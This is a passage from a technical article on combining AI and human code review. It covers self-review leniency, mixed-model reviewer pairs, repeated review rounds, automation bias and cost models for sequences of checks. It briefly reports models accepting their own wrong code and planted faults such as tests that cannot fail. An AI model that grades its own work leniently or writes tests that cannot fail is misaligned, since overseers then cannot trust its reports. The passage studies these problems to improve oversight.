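The experiment also gives direct evidence that models review their own code more leniently. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. The reviews took place in new sessions with the author's identity removed, so starting a new session does not remove this bias. GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models'. But they also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. A model that is stricter with other models' code is therefore not necessarily a good reviewer of it.

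Opus 5.5 reviewed its own code leniently, but the other available models were poor alternatives. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code, and Opus 5 did hardly better, accepting 88% of the wrong code by other models. The GPT models rejected about half of the correct code by other models.

### Two reviews by one model or by two

So far each change has had one reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also measured what a second reviewer adds. The study used 30 pieces of work written by a model (Claude Opus 4.6, according to the run logs), each with five planted errors. The same model, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed the work in 900 sessions overall. In the comparison below, the reviewers saw only the work, not the request behind it.

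| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| One fresh-session review | 56 (37.3%) |
| One review by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two fresh-session reviews | 64 (42.7%) |
| One fresh-session review and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| The same two and one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 (58.0%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two fresh-session reviews did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006 after correction). Neither reviewer in the mixed pair found 65 of the errors (43%). If the two had the same individual results but missed errors independently, they would both have missed 36%. This puts ρ at about 0.31, which is low enough for the second reviewer to catch many of the errors the first one misses.

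The gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. A single review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as the two fresh-session reviews together. On the same 29 pieces, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). A third reviewer found only two more errors. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better on its own than Claude.

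For a team that writes software, the biggest limitation is that only ten of the 30 pieces were code. The others were technical tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean. On code, fresh-session review scored 40.7% on a combined measure of precision and recall, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored much higher than fresh-session review. The mixed pair's advantage could therefore come largely from the prose pieces.

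The measurements have weaknesses too. A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and it counted any finding that named the right line. The fresh-session reviews varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the main comparison uses the best of these for the mixed pair. Mixed pairs still found more in the other combinations of runs, with 45% to 57% of the errors compared with 30% to 43% for fresh-session pairs.

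Song also excluded one of the three same-session runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. The raw output of the other reviews by Claude is also missing, including the fresh-session reviews in the table. The exclusion changes a conclusion that many teams rely on. With the run included, same-session review scored 24.5% on the combined measure, clearly below the 28.6% for fresh-session review. Without it, same-session review scored 27.1%, and the difference is no longer significant. These data therefore don't show that a fresh session finds many more errors, but there are still good reasons to start one, since it takes little effort and the reviewer can't repeat the generator's justification.

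### Repeated rounds

In Song's experiment, asking the model to check the work again in the same conversation, concentrating on parts it had not mentioned, made the results worse. The second report scored 21.7%, significantly below a review in a fresh session. In an earlier study by Song, extra rounds of review increased false alarms by 62% without uncovering more errors. A model that has already reported all the real faults it can find will probably report doubtful ones if asked for more.

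More rounds of repair can help if something outside the model supplies new information. Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests to tell GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that a change was wrong, and repeated the message after every failed repair. Over eight rounds, the share of failures repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth. A single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. A team is therefore better off making the check more informative than adding rounds.

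### A better procedure or a better model

A team can also keep one model and give it a more elaborate review procedure. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) expected the procedure to matter more than the choice of model, and tested this with a design and decision rule fixed in advance. A small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and a large one, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed files with 16 known defects and corrected files as controls. In 184 runs, each model used either a structured protocol of about 54 kilobytes or a one-sentence prompt.

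When only full matches counted, the large model found 16.7 percentage points more of the defects than the small one. The protocol lowered the share found by 6.3 points, which could be chance. The small model with the protocol scored 22.9 points below the large model with one sentence.

The results were less clear on Kwon's primary measure, which also counted partial matches. The large model led by 5.2 points, which could be due to chance, while the protocol lowered the result by 7.3 points. Kwon's decision rule did not cover a protocol that made reviews worse, so the official outcome was "cannot decide".

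In an earlier experiment by Kwon, the protocol found 25% of eight defects and a short prompt found none. But both sets of reviews ran in the same session, and the grader knew which reviews had used the protocol. With separate sessions and blind grading, the protocol found 6 defects in 24 opportunities and the short prompt found 5.

The experiment does not show that procedures are useless. The protocol was both more structured and much longer than the prompt, and its length may have hurt its results. Results differed between the conditions on only about 12 of the defects, and both models belong to one family. A few team-specific rules in a `REVIEW.md` file also differ from a long general procedure, so the findings may not apply to them.

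### When another model is worth paying for

The evidence favours spending first on the generator. In Xiang and colleagues' study, the better generator on its own beat every pairing with the weaker one, and it cost less than any setup with a reviewer. If a team has to use a weaker generator, perhaps because it runs on the company's own computers, a stronger reviewer from any provider is the most promising choice. Having a weaker model rewrite a stronger one's code adds cost and can remove working code. If the weaker model reviews at all, it should only comment.

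For a second review, the strength of the reviewer and its independence both matter, and the formula can weigh them against each other. Take a strong reviewer that misses 30% of faults, with invented correlations for two possible partners:

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | ρ with the first | Both miss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker model from another company | 60% | 0.3 | 24.7% | 5.3 points |
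| The strong model again, in a fresh session | 30% | 0.6 | 21.6% | 8.4 points |
| An equally strong model from another company | 30% | 0.3 | 15.3% | 14.7 points |

The weaker outsider is the worst second reviewer, even though its errors overlap less with the first reviewer's. An equally strong outsider is the best, which agrees with Song's result for a mixed pair, but this has not yet been shown for code. A third model is hard to justify on Song's figures. For a fault like (e), another model increases the cost and adds little benefit.

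Since none of the published pairings will match a team's own models and code, the team should measure ρ itself. For example, it can run each reviewer on the changes that introduced 100 old bugs and count the misses. If each reviewer misses 40 and both miss 30, ρ is (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.58, and the second reviewer has found 10 bugs that the first missed. The team should also run the first reviewer again on the same changes. If the repeat run also finds 10 more bugs, the second reviewer adds no more than a repeat run does. The trial should also include changes without known bugs, because a reviewer that rejects more than half of all changes, as GPT-6 Astra did in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, can appear to catch many bugs.

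## Using human reviewers where they add something

A second model can't settle fault (e), the refund of the list price, because it lacks a fact about the shop. The person who handles refunds knows that fact and can supply it without reading any Python.

### What a person can judge

A programmer who has never dealt with the shop's sales may well miss the fault in the refund function, because `list_price` looks as correct to them as it does to a model. It therefore matters a lot who reviews the code.

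Companies mostly choose reviewers who know the code. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton (2026) studied in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Random assignment would have given 17.2%. But someone can know the refund code well and still not know the refund policy. The author of a change can get around this by asking a question that can be answered without reading the code: "A customer bought an 80-euro jacket for 60 euros, and the function returns 80. Is that right?"

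Catching wrong behaviour is also the smaller part of what reviewers do. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues that reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, and only 23% concerned what the code did. Suppose the shop already has a function that refunds customers for cancelled deliveries, and the agent writes a second one for returns. Both work, so no test fails. When the payment provider changes its rules, somebody may update one and forget the other. An AI reviewer can notice the duplication, but whether the two should stay separate depends on what the shop plans to do with them.

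Review also spreads knowledge. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who has read it, and without a reviewer, nobody at the shop would know how refunds work.

Finally, somebody has to be accountable for a change after it is merged. Open-source projects increasingly require this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 74% require a human to be involved. Yang and colleagues recommend that an accountable person make the final decision on consequential changes, and that people keep responsibility for a project's values and long-term upkeep.

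### How fast people can read code

Code review began as a much slower procedure, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). About four people studied the code separately, then went through it together while a moderator kept them to finding errors instead of fixing them. Fagan gave a pace of about 125 lines an hour for the preparation and 150 for the meeting. In one program at the insurance company Aetna, inspections of the design and the code found 82% of all the errors detected. The true share was probably lower, since some errors may never have been detected.

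At Fagan's pace, a group of four needs about 59 person-hours to review 1,000 lines of code. Reviewing the million lines that Codex wrote for Lopopolo's team at OpenAI would take roughly 29 person-years.

Most companies moved to lighter reviews, in which one or two people read a change at their own desks. The best-known measurements come from SmartBear's 2006 study of 2,500 such reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes were large or when they read quickly. SmartBear recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

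These limits are sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. SmartBear, which ran the study, sold the review software that Cisco used. The study also counted only the defects that reviewers reported, without knowing how many there were. Reviewers may have reported fewer defects per line in large changes because there were fewer to find, since large changes often contain mechanical edits, such as renaming a variable in 50 files.

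Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of recall at that kind of speed, because they planted the issues themselves. Developers working without AI took an average of 42 minutes to review programs averaging about 250 lines, or around 360 lines an hour, and found a median of half the planted issues.

Comparable figures for people reading generated code are scarce, and the existing studies mostly measure effort. Rahman and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues found human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That could mean the code was worse or the reviewers trusted it less. Human reviewers do let bugs through, including half of those in CRBugBench.

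### More code and slower reviews

Agents greatly increase the amount of code people have to read. Chen and Stratton measured the effect with data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineers' work. The data combine activity on GitHub, calendars and Jira, a program where teams record tasks and mark them resolved once the work is in production.

A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because reviews might have become slower everywhere. Chen and Stratton therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at firms that had not adopted agents. With invented numbers:

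| | Review time before | Review time after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopts agents in March | 20 hours | 31 hours | +11 hours |
| Firm that has not adopted agents yet | 16 hours | 18 hours | +2 hours |

The estimated effect of the agents is 11 − 2 = 9 hours. This estimate relies on the assumption that both firms would have changed by the same amount without agents, even if they started from different levels. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that buying such software involves security checks, legal approval and trials, which take longer at some firms than at others for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. Because firms adopt at different times, a late adopter can serve as a comparison until it adopts agents itself.

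The paper has changed considerably between versions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version, whose data run to August 2026, covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026). The November results below come from Woodruff. The August figures on review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article.

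| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per change | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In the August version, the share of changes that reviewers sent back for revision also nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%.

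The estimate in the last row of the table changed the most between versions. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but their best estimate in November was higher than that. Newer agents may have started to produce more finished work, but the set of firms also changed, so comparing the versions can't show whether they did. Either way, finished work grew much less than code did. Larger tasks don't seem to explain the gap. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

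Reviews may have slowed down because the agents' drafts need more repair. Changes did not get larger on average, but reviewers sent more of them back and commented more on each. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this by letting AI affect the quality of the code as well as its quantity.

Firms may also have become stricter about review. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company required senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. If a firm introduces such a rule at the same time as the agents, the assumption behind the method fails, because the estimate then includes the effect of the rule. This was one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are.

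Reviewers may also have had more changes than they could handle. On one project, only one senior engineer could approve changes, and they looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week. A backlog would explain why the wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9% in the November version, but not why reviewers sent more changes back.

Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Woodruff reports that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. If the review labour figure and the 35.7% rise in submitted changes cover the same work, review labour per change rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 = 1.057). Most of the extra review time would then be waiting, including waiting between rounds, and a team could shorten that wait without reading less carefully.

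The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults, which fits the rise in changes they send back. But the study has no data on outages, and firms that pay to have their engineering work analysed may be more careful than most.

### From writing code to shipping it

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern among individual developers in a separate study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI and found that the two groups had not been diverging before adoption.

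With autocomplete, local agents and autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of edits) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. For local agents, lines of code rose by 741% while releases rose by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production function in which the output of each stage combines with human work at the next. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can replace the other. If code X and human work H have equal weight, output is

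Y = (½·X^r + ½·H^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) / σ

They estimate σ at 0.25, so r = −3. Starting from X = H = 1, these are some results for a single stage, with equal weights assumed for simplicity:

| Code X | Human work H | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24%, and unlimited code would add only two more percentage points. Output rises by 80% if human work increases by 50% alongside the 2.8-fold increase in code.

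However, the data don't show that review is the scarce human work. The scarce work could also be deciding what to build, planning releases or supporting customers. Releases may also contain more features than they used to, which a count of releases wouldn't show. The study covers mainly public projects and measures quality only by ratings and downloads. Chen and Stratton's evidence is more useful on this point because they observed reviews directly.

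Chen and Stratton's November version also simulates the next five years. Software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Such a long projection depends heavily on the model, but it shows why managers will want faster reviews. Woodruff warns that a team can speed up reviews by approving changes that nobody has understood, and that this looks the same on a dashboard as a real improvement.

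### Do reviewers grow careless?

The day before reading the November version, Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to the large volume of code by approving it without much thought. Chen and Stratton's results changed Woodruff's mind by showing that reviewers at those firms took longer and commented more.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after coding agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to broader trends in software development rather than to the agents.

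The comparison projects have no visible agents, but their developers may still use AI to write code or help them review. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their controls from a year earlier. If AI made reviewers more permissive in both groups, Awan's method would subtract that effect. The evidence therefore counts against a large effect of agents on the projects that use them, but it can't rule out an effect of AI on the whole profession.

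Awan found one large difference linked to agents, a 76.8% increase in the length of descriptions of code changes. Tests also improved slightly. Longer descriptions are not necessarily better, because agents write many of them and a confident description can mislead a reader.

The studies may have reached opposite findings on speed because their settings differed. Companies pay their reviewers and can order them to be strict, while open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Neither study can show whether reviewers became more careless, because neither measured the share of faults they caught before and after developers began using agents.

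### Giving the reviewer an AI review

A narrower form of carelessness is automation bias, in which people rely too much on an automated aid. A reviewer who accepts a false alarm because a tool raised it makes an error of commission, and one who misses a fault because the tool didn't flag it makes an error of omission. With AI review, errors of omission are harder to notice because no comment marks the fault.

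Tufano and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers start from an AI review. They had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, carry out 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs, with 48 issues planted across 12 versions of the programs. A third of the reviews started with no existing review, a third started from a GPT-4 review, and a third started from a review that correctly named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves but told the developers it was automatic, to imitate a future tool that misses nothing.

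| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

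GPT-4's reviews made the final reports longer but didn't help find more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of all the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the other issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already clear, but missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

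Developers who read GPT-4's review first also searched less widely. Excluding the issues they kept from that review, their final reviews contained 4.7 issues, compared with 7.7 for developers who started from nothing. This loses much of the benefit of having two reviewers. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about 50%. Merging a separate review from each would find about 71% if their misses were independent, or about 64% if the misses had a correlation of 0.3. Developers who read GPT-4's review first found 50%.

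The experiment is small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may lack statistical power. In their regression, the estimated effect of GPT-4's reviews on the odds of finding a planted issue is very close to zero, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. The differences in time were not significant either. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, so the results may not apply to security faults. The two developers who rated severity agreed only modestly.

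Current AI reviewers are far better than GPT-4, so the complete review is the more relevant condition. Developers kept all of its findings, so they benefited from a good reviewer. They did not save time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. AI review may therefore help a company catch more faults, but it may not shorten human review.

OpenAI reported a more encouraging result in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The company trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT, partly by having people insert bugs and then grade the model's critiques. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid contractors did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

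In both experiments, people who received a list of findings filtered it more than they extended it. CriticGPT's list was good, so filtering it produced a good review. GPT-4's list left out more than half of the planted issues, and the developers added few of the missing ones.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that human reviewers read the code before seeing the AI review. A team can keep most of the speed of automation by sending the AI's comments to the author, who fixes the real problems before human review. The reviewer then reads cleaner code and opens the AI's remaining comments only after writing down their own. This order duplicates some effort, so it makes most sense for changes where a missed fault would have serious consequences.

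### Preparing a change for a human reader

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what makes an AI-written change worth reviewing. Most did not reject such changes outright. They wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a contributor who answers questions and a named owner after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work them out, which Rahman and colleagues call reviewability debt. The survey recorded stated preferences, so it doesn't show that changes that meet these conditions contain fewer faults. But somebody has to do this work, and the author can usually do it faster than the reviewer.

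For the refund function, the author could submit a description like this:

```markdown
Purpose: customers can return an order within 30 days.
Please decide: a customer who bought in a sale gets back the
  price paid, not the list price. Is that right?
Cases, all run as tests (log attached):
  bought 1 March, returned 30 March      -> refund
  bought 1 March, returned 31 March      -> no refund
  80-euro jacket bought for 60 euros     -> 60 euros back
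  order belongs to another customer      -> no refund
Not checked: orders paid partly with a gift card.
Owner after the merge: payments team.
```

The person who handles refunds can check the question and the four cases in a couple of minutes. An agent can draft the description, but a person should decide what goes under "Please decide", because an agent that has misread the policy won't raise the question. Without the attached log, a reviewer can't tell whether anyone ran the tests.

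The reviewer should read the cases and the tests before the code. If the agent had written its own tests, they would include a refund on 31 March, and someone who knows the policy could object at once. Finding the same fault in the comparison `> 30` requires working out how Python counts the days between two dates. A list of cases also makes gaps easier to see, such as a missing case with another customer's order.

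*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini et al., 2019) reports an experiment with 93 developers on whether reviewers should read the tests or the main code first. Those who began with the tests found more defects in the tests and as many in the main code as those who began with the code, but they noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code. Reading tests first is often still worthwhile for generated code, because a wrong test can let an incorrect function pass for years. Starting with the code is better when the reviewer mainly needs to judge the design.

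The order of files also affects which bugs reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed the same kind of change with the files in different orders. Reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Review tools often sort files alphabetically, so the author of a change should tell reviewers where to begin.

Both people and models review small changes better. Yang and colleagues recommend splitting unrelated edits because AI reviewers caught fewer bugs in large and mixed changes. They also cite earlier studies in which a smaller share of the comments on large changes was useful. The shop could first submit the function that looks up a customer's own orders, then the refund function that uses it. The first change needs a reviewer who understands access to customer data, and the second needs one who knows the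 refund policy.

Splitting a change too finely can delay it, because each part may wait separately for review. If every review takes a day to start, five dependent changes can take a week. The author should therefore split a change where the parts need different reviewers or raise different questions, and keep together edits that only make sense as a whole. Companies such as Meta also route changes according to risk to ration reviewers' time.

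## Working out the cost and coverage of a combination

Human reviewers' time is usually the most expensive part of checking code. To decide whether an hour of it is worth paying for, a team can estimate how many faults the cheaper checks have missed and what those faults would cost if they reached customers.

### What a sequence of checks costs

The cost of a sequence has three parts:

total = changes reaching each check × cost of running it
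  + false alarms × cost of handling one
  + escaped faults × cost of each

*A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) gives a fuller version that adds the cost of setting up each check, the cost of repairs and the chance that an escaped fault ever causes a failure. Each check has a separate probability of missing each fault. To combine several checks, Wagner multiplies these probabilities for each fault, then adds up the results across faults. The simpler method of multiplying the checks' average miss rates assumes that all faults are equally hard to find.

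All inputs in this example are illustrative. A team produces 1,000 changes, and 100 of them contain one fault each. When a check finds a fault, the author repairs it and the change goes on to the next check, so each check runs 1,000 times.

| Check | Cost per change | Share of remaining faults it catches | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | $0.10 | 30% | 70 |
| AI review | $20 | 60% (40% with overlap) | 28 (42) |
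| Human review | $50 | 50% | 14 (21) |

The figures in brackets are for an AI reviewer that tends to miss the same faults as the other checks.

Without the AI reviewer, human reviewers would catch half of the 70 faults that the rules miss, and 35 would escape. With it, 14 escape, so the AI reviewer prevents 21 for $20,000, or about $950 each. With overlap it prevents only 14, at about $1,430 each. Human review costs $50,000 and prevents 14 of the 28 faults that reach it, at about $3,570 each. With overlap it prevents 21 of 42, at about $2,380 each. Human review costs less per fault with overlap only because the AI reviewer leaves more faults for people to find.

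These figures are also break-even points. If an escaped fault costs the team more than $3,570, human review pays for itself even without overlap. The next table shows the total cost without overlap for three possible costs of an escaped fault.

| Checks | Cost of checking | Faults escaped | Total at $400 per fault | Total at $2,000 | Total at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | $100 | 70 | **$28,100** | $140,100 | $350,100 |
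| Rules and AI | $20,100 | 28 | $31,300 | **$76,100** | $160,100 |
| Rules and people | $50,100 | 35 | $64,100 | $120,100 | $225,100 |
| All three | $70,100 | 14 | $75,700 | $98,100 | **$140,100** |

Combining rules with human reviewers but no AI reviewer is never the cheapest choice here, because the AI reviewer costs less and catches more. That conclusion depends on averages, though. The AI reviewer is almost certain to miss fault (e), the refund of the list price, with a probability close to 1. A shop that worries mainly about such faults should do the calculation for them separately.

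The price of AI review also matters a lot. If each review cost about $3, roughly the cost of a single-agent review by Opus 5 in CRBugBench, the AI layer would cost about $140 per fault prevented. The price of the rules hardly matters, even if an agent has to repair what they find. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), running a rule checker on faulty changes and having the agent repair its findings added between $0.11 and $0.82 per change, depending on the model. At those rates, 30 repairs would add at most $25.

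The cost of an escaped fault is harder to estimate. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collected older studies in which removing a fault from software already in use took between 3.9 and 250 staff-hours, typically about 27. At $100 an hour, 27 hours cost $2,700, enough to justify human review in the example with overlap but not without it. Agents may have made such repairs cheaper since then, but the 27 hours cover only the repair. If the shop overpays 500 customers by 20 euros each before anybody notices fault (e), it loses another 10,000 euros.

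When Wagner varied the inputs of a model simplified for practical use, the return depended most on the effort spent on each check, the check's chance of missing a fault, and the chance that a fault causes a failure. It depended least on the costs of setting up the checks and of repairing faults before release, so rough values are enough for those.

### Which check should go first

In the example, every change goes through every check, so the order of the checks doesn't affect the running costs. The order does matter if a change rejected by one check skips the rest.

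Suppose gates A and B reject changes independently, with probabilities qA and qB, and cost cA and cB to run. If A goes first, the average cost is cA + (1 − qA)·cB, because B runs only on changes that A lets through. If B goes first, it is cB + (1 − qB)·cA. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when

cA / qA < cB / qB

The team should therefore start with the gate that has the lowest cost per expected rejection. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, gives this rule for any number of independent tests when one failure decides the outcome. Researchers in other fields call this problem pipelined filter ordering or satisficing search, according to *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011).

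For a faulty change in the example, the ratios are $0.10 / 0.3 = $0.33 for the rules, $20 / 0.6 = $33 for the AI reviewer and $50 / 0.5 = $100 for people. With the gates in that order, checking a faulty change until it is rejected or passes all three costs $28.10 on average, compared with $60.02 in the reverse order. Over 100 faulty changes, the better order saves about $3,200. This is less than 5% of the total checking cost, because the 900 correct changes go through all three gates in any order. A good order saves more when a larger share of changes is faulty.

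The rule can fail when the gates' catches overlap. Imagine three gates for faulty changes:

- Gate A costs $1 and catches 40% of them.
- Gate B costs $2 and catches 60%, including everything that A catches.
- Gate C costs $3 and catches the 40% that B misses.

The rule puts them in the order A, B, C, at an average cost of 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = $3.40 per faulty change. Running B and then C catches just as much for 2 + 0.4 × 3 = $3.20, so gate A can be dropped. With only a few gates, a team can compare every order on its own records. When there are many dependent tests, finding the best order is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, but Ünlüyurt cites an algorithm that finds an order costing at most four times the minimum.

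False alarms can also distort the rule's results, because a cheap gate that rejects half of all correct changes has a very low cost per rejection. A team should count only rejections of faulty changes and add the cost of false alarms separately. The rule also ignores waiting time. Running the tests and the AI review at the same time may waste a few reviews on changes that fail the tests, but authors get results sooner.

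### Why most alarms can be false

The share of changes that are faulty, called the base rate, has a large effect on how far a team can trust an alarm. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 60% of faulty changes and 15% of correct ones. Of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty. The reviewer flags 60 of those and 135 of the 900 correct ones, so only 60 of its 195 alarms, or 31%, are about faulty changes. In general:

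share of alarms that are right = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of correct changes that the reviewer flags. With the same reviewer, 80% of alarms would be right if half of the changes were faulty, but less than 8% would be right if 2% of the changes were faulty.

Each check lowers the base rate of faults for the next one. Once the rules in the example have removed 30 faults, the AI reviewer gets 70 faulty changes and 930 correct ones. It now raises 42 correct alarms and about 140 false ones, so only 23% of its alarms are correct, although the reviewer hasn't changed. If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each false alarm, at $100 an hour, this adds $3,500. The cost per fault prevented rises from $950 to about $1,120.

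Benchmarks can overstate how often a reviewer's rejections are right, because they often contain a much higher share of faulty changes than real work does. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong changes and only 2 of the 35 correct ones, so 94% of its rejections were right.

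In a much larger set of agents' changes to Django that had passed the same tests, the stricter tests rejected 16.7%. At that base rate, about 65% of Opus 5.5's rejections would be right, and 90.9% of the changes it accepted would be correct, compared with 83.3% without a reviewer.

The cost of catching each additional wrong change also depends on the base rate. In the experiment, raising Opus 5.5's effort from low to medium cost $0.41 per additional wrong change caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. If 16.7% of changes were wrong, those costs would be about $1.50 and $8.40. Both are far less than the cost of an engineer's time, so a team might still choose high effort. But going from medium to high caught only one more wrong change in the experiment, which could easily be luck.

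### Measuring catch rates with planted faults

Published averages are a poor substitute for a team's own figures. Across the studies in Wagner's survey, inspections by people found 34% of faults on average, but individual results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%. A team can measure its own checks by planting faults in copies of correct changes and seeing which check stops each fault. Some of the changes should stay correct, to measure false alarms.

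*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) tests a combination of automatic checks and an AI reviewer on a system whose agents write tools to analyse X-ray data. Zhou planted 65 faults, such as invented values, a swapped sign and tests that can't fail, and added 69 controls without planted faults. The automatic checks stopped 18 of the faults, and the AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the other 47. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, mostly because it judged their tests to be incomplete. At those rates, if 10% of real changes were faulty, only about one rejection in six would be of a faulty change.

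That way of counting is somewhat harsh, because most of the objections to the controls were about real weaknesses. A team should therefore check its controls carefully before treating every rejection of one as a false alarm.

Zhou then switched off one check at a time. Without either the scan for invented results or the automatic run of each tool's tests, the reviewer caught every fault that the missing check had stopped. Without the reviewer, 46 of the 65 faults got through. On these faults, each automatic check reduced the number of reviews but added nothing to coverage. A team that records only which check stopped each fault first will miss this overlap. Running every check on every planted fault would show it.

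The reviewer's result of 46 out of 47 is probably too high, because Zhou took 11 of the planted faults from objections that the reviewing agent had raised in earlier work, so it was already known to notice faults of that kind. Results also varied by model. The eight models that Zhou compared as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 faults and rejected between none and 40 of the controls. The model that caught the most faults also rejected the most controls.

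Planted faults rarely occur in the same proportions as real ones, but a team can correct for this by weighting the detection rate for each type of fault by that type's share of real faults. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of planted injections and 30% of planted misreadings of the request. If the team planted equal numbers of each, the average is 60%. If four out of five of its real faults are misreadings and the rest are injections, the figure to use in the cost model is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

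### Auditing merged changes

To find out which faults escape, a team can draw a random sample of merged changes and have someone examine them much more thoroughly than in a normal review. If the team looks only at changes that led to complaints, it will miss the faults that nobody has noticed yet.

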